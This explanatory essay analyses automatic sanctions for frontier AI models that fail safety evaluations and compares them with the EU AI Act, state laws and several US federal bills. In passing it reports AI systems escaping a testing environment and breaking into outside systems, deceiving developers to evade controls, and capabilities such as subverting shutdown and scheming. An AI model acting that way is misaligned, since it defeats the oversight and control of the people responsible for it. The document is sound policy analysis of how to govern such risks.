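# Automatic sanctions for failed AI safety evaluations: the case for and against removing regulatory discretion

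## What an automatic sanction is and which decisions it removes

An automatic sanction for a failed AI safety evaluation is a penalty or restriction that takes effect by law as soon as an AI model fails a test that the law specified in advance. No official has to decide first whether the developer broke the law or whether the case calls for action.

The proposal concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. One imaginary clause, which comes from no statute or bill, serves as the example from here on:

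> A developer may not release a frontier model that, when tested under the published protocol, complies with 10% or more of the 200 harmful requests in the official test set. A developer that breaches this ban owes a fixed sum for each day of the breach.

The failed test is the trigger, the event that brings the sanction into effect. The threshold for failing is 20 compliant answers out of 200, so a model that gives 19 may go on sale. A model that reaches the threshold may not, and if its developer releases it anyway, the developer starts to owe the daily sum without any further decision.

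The main argument for such a rule is that every developer whose model fails faces the same consequence, promptly and with certainty. The main argument against it is that tests can be wrong and circumstances differ, so a rule that leaves no room for judgement will sometimes penalise developers that don't deserve it, or penalise those that do too harshly.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made a related proposal, calling for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". These policies would set safety requirements rather than impose fines. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if it slowed. The paper also called for oversight bodies with the authority to act fast, so officials would still have a role.

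Several AI companies have adopted a voluntary version, the "if-then commitment", in which a predefined result triggers a particular safety measure. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), such commitments settle who will act and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed, and states should have the power to enforce them. The closest match to the imagined clause is in the *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of xAI, the company behind the Grok models. xAI made release conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and kept that limit in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated four months later. But xAI wrote the rule, applied it to itself and could change it.

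### The decisions between a test result and a penalty

After a bad result, a regulator with ordinary powers must decide whether the model really failed the test, whether the failure breaches the law, whether to respond and how severely. A regulatory finding is an official decision, with reasons, that a developer broke a rule or that a risk is unacceptable. Discretion is the legal freedom to choose whether to act, against whom and how severely.

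That freedom can be very wide. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), if tests fail to show that a model is acceptably safe, a regulator could order more tests, more safeguards or further training, or refuse to authorise release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds publishing the names of developers that break the rules, fining them and, in egregious cases, shutting them out of the market. So one developer might be asked for more data and another banned, even though both their models complied with 11% of the requests.

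There is some reason to expect the milder response. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that because no system of governance can prevent every failure, regulators struggle to justify stringent penalties for isolated ones. A duty that looks absolute on paper therefore becomes something like due diligence in practice. This argument rests on legal reasoning, with examples that include British financial regulation, rather than on a count of cases. If it is right, the main effect of an automatic sanction would be to stop regulators from softening the duty case by case.

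Discretion also has a legitimate use in applying the principle of proportionality, under which a sanction must not exceed what its aim and the gravity of the breach justify. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that regulators keep some discretion over whether a measure meets that test when the answer depends on a complex, case-specific assessment that a court could not easily repeat in hindsight.

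The imagined clause removes three of the four decisions, because the legislature has already decided that 20 compliant answers make release a breach, that the ban applies, and what the penalty is for each day. The remaining decision, whether the model failed, only requires counting the compliant answers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls requirements of this type "hard standards" and gives the example of an aviation rule that a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a stated reliability. The paper favours hard standards where they are feasible, because broad guidelines leave more to the assessor's opinion and make it harder to hold anyone to account.

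But much still depends on judgement, most of it exercised earlier in the process. Someone has to choose the test, and for some of the gravest risks that choice is still open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed US federal framework, notes that even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Under the framework, a government body would develop these methods later with the firms whose models it would measure. A developer that helps write the 200 requests may gain more than it could have by pleading with an enforcement officer.

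Somebody also has to set the threshold. The imagined clause gives no reason for choosing 10% rather than 5% or 1%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the problems that still need research.

Then somebody has to run the test, and the results may depend heavily on the set-up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluators to record the system's version, its environment, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the criteria for success. For the imagined clause, the protocol would have to specify whether testers make one attempt per request or ten, whether they leave the commercial product's content filter on, and whether a vague or half-complete answer counts as compliance. Any of these choices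 could change a model's count of compliant answers from 15 to 25.

The last remaining decision is whether to make an exception. A waiver is a power to suspend an automatic sanction in a particular case. The imagined clause has none, but a legislature could add one, for example to let a hospital keep using a banned model until it finds a replacement. A waiver gives officials back the choice of whether to act, but it reverses the default, because the sanction stays in force if they do nothing.

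xAI's experience with its own limits gives an idea of how much an exception can swallow. Alongside the numbers, the company stated that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. Its policy also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. When xAI reported the MASK results of a coding model, it wrote that they raised no serious concern, since it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the limit contained no exception for intended use. The company had in effect granted itself an informal waiver. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the final decision reflects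 "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which is discretion in so many words.

### Four forms of the clause

A legislature can remove some of a regulator's discretion without removing all of it. The table gives four versions of the imagined clause, ordered from the least remaining discretion to the most. The time limits are also imagined.

| Form | How the clause would read | What an official decides after the test |
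| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully automatic | A developer may not release a model that complies with 20 or more of the 200 requests, and owes a fixed sum for each day of breach. | Nothing |
| Automatic, with prompt review afterwards | The ban and the daily sum apply at once. If the developer objects, a reviewer hears the case within 14 days and lifts both if the testers miscounted or departed from the protocol. | Whether the test result is correct |
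| Rebuttable presumption | Developers must safeguard their models adequately. Compliance with 20 or more requests proves a breach of this duty unless the developer shows otherwise within 30 days. If it cannot, the ban and the daily sum apply. | Whether the developer has shown that the model meets the standard |
| Discretionary action guided by listed factors | If a model complies with 20 or more requests, the regulator may ban its release and may set a daily penalty up to a maximum. The regulator must consider the possible harm, the safeguards around the model, the developer's record and the benefits of release. | Whether there is a breach, whether to act and how severely |

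Suppose a model complies with 22 requests. Its developer says the graders misread three harmless answers, which would bring the count to 19. The developer also says customers will reach the model only through a content filter, which the testers had switched off, as the protocol required.

Under the fully automatic form, neither of the developer's objections affects the ban, which stands until the model passes a new test or a court intervenes. With prompt review, the ban also starts at once, but the reviewer regrades the three answers and lifts the ban within two weeks if the developer is right about them. The objection about the filter would not lift the ban, because the testers followed the protocol.

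The rebuttable presumption lets the developer argue both points. The legal standard becomes adequate safeguards, and the test is only evidence of whether the model meets it. But the burden of proof shifts to the developer, who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The model could also be on sale during the 30 days unless the law forbids it, so a drafter would need to close that gap.

With listed factors, the regulator may weigh the regrading, the filter and much else, and may find a breach but take no action. Proposals to let governments block dangerous releases belong in this category because the government decides whether to block, rather than a test result triggering a ban. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes one such proposal, by the AI developer Anthropic.

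Strictly speaking, only the first two rows of the table contain automatic sanctions. A rebuttable presumption automates the finding, and only provisionally.

### What it means to fail

The imagined clause depends on one kind of test, and "fail" means something different for each kind. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) distinguishes capabilities (what models can do) from propensities (how they tend to behave). Tests of safeguards are a third kind. xAI groups its concerns similarly, into dual-use capabilities, concerning propensities and "abuse potential", such as vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

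A model fails a capability evaluation by doing well on it. Testers cannot safely ask a model to help build a biological weapon, so they use a harmless substitute. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a set of questions about bioweapon development, on which a score above 50% would be worrying.

A behaviour evaluation measures tendencies such as deception or flattery. MASK, for instance, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model fails if it misbehaves too often, however skilled it is. In a safeguard evaluation, testers act as attackers, and the model fails if they get past its refusal training and filters. The imagined clause uses a safeguard evaluation.

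One kind of evaluation result is poor evidence about another. Proof that a model has an ability is weak evidence of when, or how reliably, the model will use it, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). A test of safeguards is likewise poor evidence of ability. A weak model that answers all 200 harmful requests with useless instructions would fail the imagined clause, while one with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass if it complied with only 19. The risk also depends on more than these properties of the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has developers examine "affordances", roughly the tools and access that a model has in use.

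This difference matters most for assigning blame. A failed safeguard test shows that a protection did not work, and the developer is responsible for protections. A capability result doesn't necessarily show that anyone did anything wrong, since a model that is good at biology in general tends to be good at the dangerous parts too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards as a precaution.

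Most existing schemes treat capability results this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a capability threshold as the point where more safety measures become necessary. A developer may go ahead below it, or above it with adequate measures in place. Clymer and colleagues write one such rule as a logical condition, under which a system is probably safe if it cannot copy itself across the internet unaided, or if its developer has secured its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitors its actions well enough. Under the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it and assess the model again.

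Some companies go further at the top of their scales. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI requires safeguards for a "high" capability. For a "critical" one, it also requires a halt to development until its safeguards and security meet the standard for that level. Meta rules out release at "high" risk.

A capability version of the imagined clause would therefore need a different second half. It might forbid developers to release any model that answers more than half of the bioweapon questions correctly unless they have secured the weights and monitor use, and charge the daily sum for violations. The trigger would still be a number, but an official would have to decide whether the security and monitoring were good enough, unless the law set a test for that too.

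## What AI laws and bills do after a failed evaluation

No AI law in force imposes a penalty or ban for a failed safety evaluation without an official's decision, and the main bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would not do so either. These laws and bills give officials powers to use after a bad result, but the powers vary considerably in how fast officials can act and how much they have to prove.

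### The laws in force

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. If a model that complied with 22 of the 200 harmful requests were on sale in Europe, Article 92 would allow the Commission to test it directly or appoint independent experts to do so. If the result were bad, Article 93 would let the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction based on an evaluation only if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at Union level. The Commission may talk to the developer first, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make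 them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that intentionally or negligently broke the rules, refused access to the model or ignored a measure under Article 93. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, hear the reply and set a proportionate amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

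These articles don't assign a fixed meaning to 22 compliant answers, and the Commission has no deadline for responding to them. The Act leaves the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines to implementing regulations. Those can add steps and safeguards, but they can't change the Act's "may" to "must" because they rank below the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A test result therefore has legal force only if the developer's own framework attaches a consequence to it. If a company's framework says it will not release a model that scores above 10% on a test, and it releases one that scores 11%, the state's Attorney General may sue, and a court may impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. But a framework that leaves release to an "overall judgment", as xAI's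 does, gives the Attorney General very little to enforce.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban and largely follows California's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Even the failed bans would have gone less far than a numerical trigger, because someone would have had to decide whether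 each model's risk was unreasonable.

### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Representative Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on richer developers. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an independent verification organisation, which is a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department.

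The auditor reports at least every six months on whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test score alone decides this. Each auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, so two auditors could give the same model different tests. An auditor that counted 22 compliant answers could still conclude that the benefits outweighed the risk.

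If the auditor finds a deficiency, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate, and the developer must send the results to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original report. The model can stay on sale during this process. A developer that refuses to hire an auditor, denies it access or fails to respond to its report risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for receiving a bad report or for responding with a plan the auditor considers inadequate, although the Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

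A ban requires a separate emergency procedure. An auditor that sees an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", so a model that could already help someone build a weapon might qualify even if nobody is about to use it.

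The timetable is tight:

- The Secretary starts with a provisional order, on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and carries the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
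- The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written reasons and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

So a developer that waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing might get its answer on day 40, which would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order. Until the Secretary issues it, no court can review the provisional order, except on a constitutional claim. The federal district court in Washington can set aside the final order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but filing the case doesn't suspend the order.

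This ban ends unless the Secretary keeps finding reasons for it, whereas the imagined clause would keep a ban in place until the model passed a new test. The Secretary must also lift this ban once the risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted.

The emergency power has some practical advantages over a fixed trigger. An order can apply to particular users, purposes or channels, and it can depend on whether certain safeguards are present. The Secretary could ban only unfiltered access to the model with the content filter in the first section. An order also extends to modified versions of the model, and to later models that the developer trains in substantial part on the model's outputs. The imagined clause has no such provision, so a developer could make a small change to a failed model, rename it and argue that the ban no longer applies.

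The weak point is the auditor's referral to the Secretary. The 72-hour duty to alert the Secretary binds only the auditors that the very largest developers have to hire, so a smaller company's model could fail every test its developer runs without any auditor having to report it. Even after a referral, the Secretary may decide to do nothing.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The new version keeps the independent auditors and the power to block models. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, which is the change most relevant to automatic sanctions. The July text would have barred states from imposing new outside-evaluation duties on developers, including requiring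 a certificate or approval before release. That provision would probably have barred a state from enacting the imagined clause with outside testers running the protocol.

### The other American proposals

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to setting a standard that a model can fail. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and require models to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and stay within them.

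Any of those standards or limits could be a number. If CAISI set a ceiling of 10% on the harmful-request test, a model at 11% would fail, leaving only the questions of whether to block it and how much to fine its developer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office promises civil penalties, due process, and "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem.

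Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service on December 3, 2026. The burden would be on the developer to win approval, so the model would stay off the market if officials did nothing. A failed test would therefore have much of the practical effect of an automatic ban, since an official who was unsure, busy or under pressure could withhold approval. But officials would keep their discretion and could approve a model despite a bad score.

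The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government "deems too dangerous", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill contains no test. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed it days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report on the website of the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) adds that the department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would also have to build the means to carry out such an order. An automatic sanction would require the same, because an immediate ban is of little use if nobody can switch the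 model off.

Anthropic's proposal gives officials the least room to act. The company published a policy framework in June 2026, and in October Politico obtained a draft bill based on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The labs could pay those evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. According to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026),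 the government would also have to prove the danger to a court before blocking a model.

An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The comparison with the FRONTIER Act seems right, based on the text as reported. The harm thresholds are nearly the same, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order first and defend it afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to win its case first.

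The penalties in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, look most like those in the imagined clause. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, the bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, bar developers from deploying one without complying with the programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The daily minimum removes some discretion over severity. But the penalty is for staying out of the programme, so a developer that takes part and gets terrible results has still complied.

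Those results would go into a plan for Congress. The bill's text, on Congress.wiki, requires the department to analyse what the tests reveal about dangers such as weaponisation, self-replication and scheming, and to use that analysis to recommend standards, certification or licensing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned about superintelligence, notes that the recommendation is due within 360 days and that even nationalisation is an option. This sequence is sensible for anyone who wants automatic sanctions later, since the thresholds would be set after a year of measurements. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported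 that month that other Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block unsafe models.

Two other proposals would ban whole classes of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit systems with certain dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill that would require independent safety testing before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems.

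A ban of this kind applies by law to every system in the class, without an order from a minister. Whether it is an automatic sanction depends on how a system enters the class. If a score on a named test puts it there, the Institute's model bill would be the nearest thing in American politics to the imagined clause. If an official or a court must decide that a system is dangerous enough, the ban still depends on a regulatory finding.

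| Law or bill | What can follow a bad result | Who decides, and by what standard | Timing and appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Risk reduction, restriction, recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission; serious and substantiated concern for risk reduction, an intentional or negligent breach for fines | No deadline to act; hearing before a fine, then the Court of Justice |
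| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General sues; breach of the developer's own framework | Ordinary courts |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General sues; breach of transparency and safety-framework duties | From January 2027; ordinary courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Suspension or restriction; up to $10 million a day for defying it | Commerce Secretary; imminent catastrophic risk | Referral in 72 hours; orders of 45 and 90 days; hearing, then court |
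| SAFE AI Act draft | Block on release; civil penalties | Commerce Secretary; government standards, unacceptable danger | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Refusal of a licence | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order to slow or shut down | Homeland Security; potential catastrophic harm | After consulting two other officials |
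| Anthropic's draft | Block on release or use | Government, then a court; imminent risk of a listed kind | Evaluator reports in 72 hours; court first |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Recommendations to Congress | Congress | Plan within 360 days |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Outright ban on the most dangerous systems | Depends on how a system enters the banned class | Testing before use or deployment |

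### What already happens without a decision

Some consequences in these laws and bills are automatic. The clearest example is in the FRONTIER Act, which forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and sets a fixed penalty of $10,000 per day. This works almost exactly like the imagined clause, except that the penalty is triggered by a missing disclosure statement instead of a failed evaluation.

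Even this penalty isn't fully automatic, because the US Attorney General or a state counterpart "may" sue to collect it but doesn't have to. It adds up to $3.65 million over a year and applies to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Lawmakers seem comfortable with automatic penalties when the facts are simple and the sums are small.

A failed evaluation has milder automatic effects. Under the same bill, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, with some redactions, so a bad score becomes public without any official asking for it. An auditor must also send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Developers must report certain incidents within 72 hours, but a model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only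 if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. There is a good reason for this exception, since researchers would run fewer such tests if they led to a federal report each time the model deceived them. A law that attached sanctions to the same tests would have to deal with the same incentive to run fewer of them.

No drafter goes further, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act give two reasons. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends the Act's reliance on private auditors by arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and nobody can say how much testing would show a system to be safe. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verifiers, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" because the technology moves too fast.

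Both objections have some force against a threshold in a statute, but less against one that a regulator can update each year. The SAFE AI Act draft assumes that the government can write standards for models to meet, and a standard clear enough to justify blocking a release could also trigger an automatic sanction. So the missing tests explain only part of the gap, and the rest is a choice to let an official make the final decision.

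### Promises to stop

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is the closest precursor to the proposal for automatic sanctions. Under their scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause certain research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all then study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume work only once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

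Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause work after a failed evaluation. In the weakest, pausing was voluntary and relied on public pressure. In the second, developers agreed among themselves to pause under certain conditions, and in the third they also shared a single auditor. In the fourth, the law required developers to run the tests and to pause after a failure. This is close to an automatic sanction, and it goes further than the imagined clause in one respect, since one company's failed test would also stop its competitors. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law, because rivals that agree to stop work together can look like a cartel.

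The commitments companies adopted were narrower. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. This was the industry's best-known if-then commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued.

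That argument is a serious one, and it also supports legislation. A promise to stop puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its competitors don't stop, so that is when the company will be tempted to rewrite it. A law that applies to every developer removes that reason, at least within one country. This case and xAI's informal exception to its own limit are two prominent examples of companies loosening a commitment once it became inconvenient. Two cases are too few to show how often companies keep such promises, but in both, nothing outside the company prevented the change.

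Legislators have partly closed that gap by making companies' frameworks enforceable. SB 53 does this, and the FRONTIER Act would add annual compliance audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Under either, a company that promised to pause after a failed test and didn't would be breaking the law. But both let the company change the promise if it publishes a justification within 30 days, so a developer that expects a bad result could amend its framework first. Enforcement probably also makes if-then commitments rarer, because a developer that has seen a competitor sued over a precise threshold has a strong reason to write a vague one.

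### The export controls on Fable

The US government has also used a power unrelated to evaluations to restrict a frontier model. In 2026 it placed export controls, which limit the transfer of goods and technology abroad, on Anthropic's Fable model, and later lifted them. It had set no test in advance, so Anthropic had no score to aim for and no agreed result that would end the restriction.

A pre-set trigger would have changed the outcome only if the test had measured the danger that worried the government. The imagined clause depends on how many harmful requests the model answers, so it would have had no bearing on a concern about, say, who had access to the model. A pass would also have protected Anthropic only if the law had stopped officials from using their other powers, which the imagined clause doesn't do. A model that complied with just 5 of the 200 requests would escape the automatic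 ban, but the government could still impose export controls.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this second problem. It would make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. If this had been law, a restriction like the one on Fable would have needed a written finding, a hearing if Anthropic asked for one, and a new justification every 90 days. But this prohibition applies only where catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason, so an official who cited trade or foreign policy instead could argue that it didn't apply.

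Such a provision can also reduce safety, because it takes away tools that a government might want when a model is dangerous in a way that no test or statute covers. The administration now relies heavily on those tools. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. A legislature that adopted an automatic sanction would have to decide whether passing the test protects a developer from all other government action or only from the sanction.

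## Theoretical arguments for fixed rules and for official judgment

Nearly all the laws and bills above leave the final decision to an official or a court. Economists and legal scholars have argued for decades about when that is wise. Most of their arguments predate AI, so each needs checking against the case of a developer whose model has failed a safety evaluation.

### Deterrence

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. Its expected loss is the probability of a sanction multiplied by the size of the sanction, a calculation the economist Gary Becker made famous in 1968.

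Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a model that failed its safety evaluation, and the fine for doing so is $300 million. If the regulator imposes the fine in 20% of cases, the expected cost is $60 million, so the developer gains $40 million on average by breaking the law. If the regulator imposes it in 95% of cases, the expected cost is $285 million, and the developer loses $185 million on average. Releasing the model is profitable on average only if the probability of a fine is below one in three.

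A legislature could also keep the probability of a fine at 20% and raise the amount. A fine above $500 million would make release unprofitable on average. But a company can't pay more than it has, and a huge fine for a first breach may be disproportionate. An official with discretion may then spare the company, which lowers the probability of a fine. The official couldn't do this if the sanction were automatic.

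A fine that is certain can still be too small to deter. California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter a release worth $100 million even if every violator paid it. If the daily fine in the imagined clause were certain, it would only have to exceed the daily profit, which is about $274,000 if the $100 million arrives evenly over a year. If the chance of paying it were 20%, it would have to exceed $1.37 million a day.

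The calculation also omits the probability that a test records a failure. A developer pays only if that happens and a sanction follows, and making the sanction automatic raises only the second probability. If a developer can arrange its testing so that a dangerous model fails only one time in five, an automatic fine of $300 million again has an expected cost of $60 million. The enforcement studies discussed later address whether companies respond to certainty in this way.

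### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Deterrence works only if the developer believes the threat. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why people may rightly disbelieve even a government that is competent, well informed and trying to do its best.

One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best available policy. People can foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees.

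The mathematics identifies the mistake. In a model with two periods, let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₂ the policy in the second period, and S the welfare of society. A change in π₂ affects S in two ways:

> Effect from the second period on: ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂)
>
> Effect through earlier expectations: (∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The best plan takes both lines into account. A policymaker who waits until the second period and then does what is best can no longer change x₁, and so ignores the second line. This is harmless only if the second line is zero, which means that expectations don't affect earlier behaviour or that the earlier behaviour doesn't matter. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who correctly weighs the entire future can still get a worse result than a fixed rule would.

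The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose good safeguards cost $20 million, an unsafe model causes $30 million of expected harm, and withdrawing it once millions of people rely on it costs them $50 million. After release, a sensible regulator leaves the model alone because withdrawal would cost more than the expected harm. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards, so society bears $30 million of expected harm that $20 million of safeguards would have prevented. If withdrawal were certain, the developer would pay for the safeguards and the model would not have to be withdrawn. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the idea to prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound, as well as to monetary policy and tax.

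How much this matters for AI depends on timing. The imagined clause bans release, so it resembles a law against building on the flood plain. Before release, no users would lose access to the model, so even a regulator with discretion should find it fairly easy to block it. The temptation to be lenient is much stronger when a new test shows that a popular model already on the market is unsafe.

A statute is an imperfect commitment because lawmakers can amend it, and legislatures have relaxed automatic penalties before. A fixed rule also blocks leniency whether the regulator is giving in to pressure or has learned something new. If 30 of the 200 requests turn out to be harmless, leniency is correct, but the rule would still prevent it. Kydland and Prescott's framework allows a rule to depend on later events, so a drafter could include an exception for faulty questions, but only by anticipating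 the problem.

Their other example, patents, applies to developers. Once an invention exists, society benefits most if everyone can copy it, but a government that allowed this would soon have fewer inventions. Similarly, a developer that spends $20 million to get below 20 compliant answers needs some assurance that officials won't block the model anyway. The commitment argument therefore supports both penalties for models that fail and protection for models that pass, at least from sanctions for the risk that the test measures.

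### Lobbying and unequal treatment

Kydland and Prescott assume a well-meaning policymaker. Real regulators also face political pressure and can come to serve the industry they oversee (known as capture). If an official can decide whether to block a release worth $100 million, the developer has good reason to spend heavily on influencing that decision. An automatic sanction removes this incentive because no official chooses whether to apply it.

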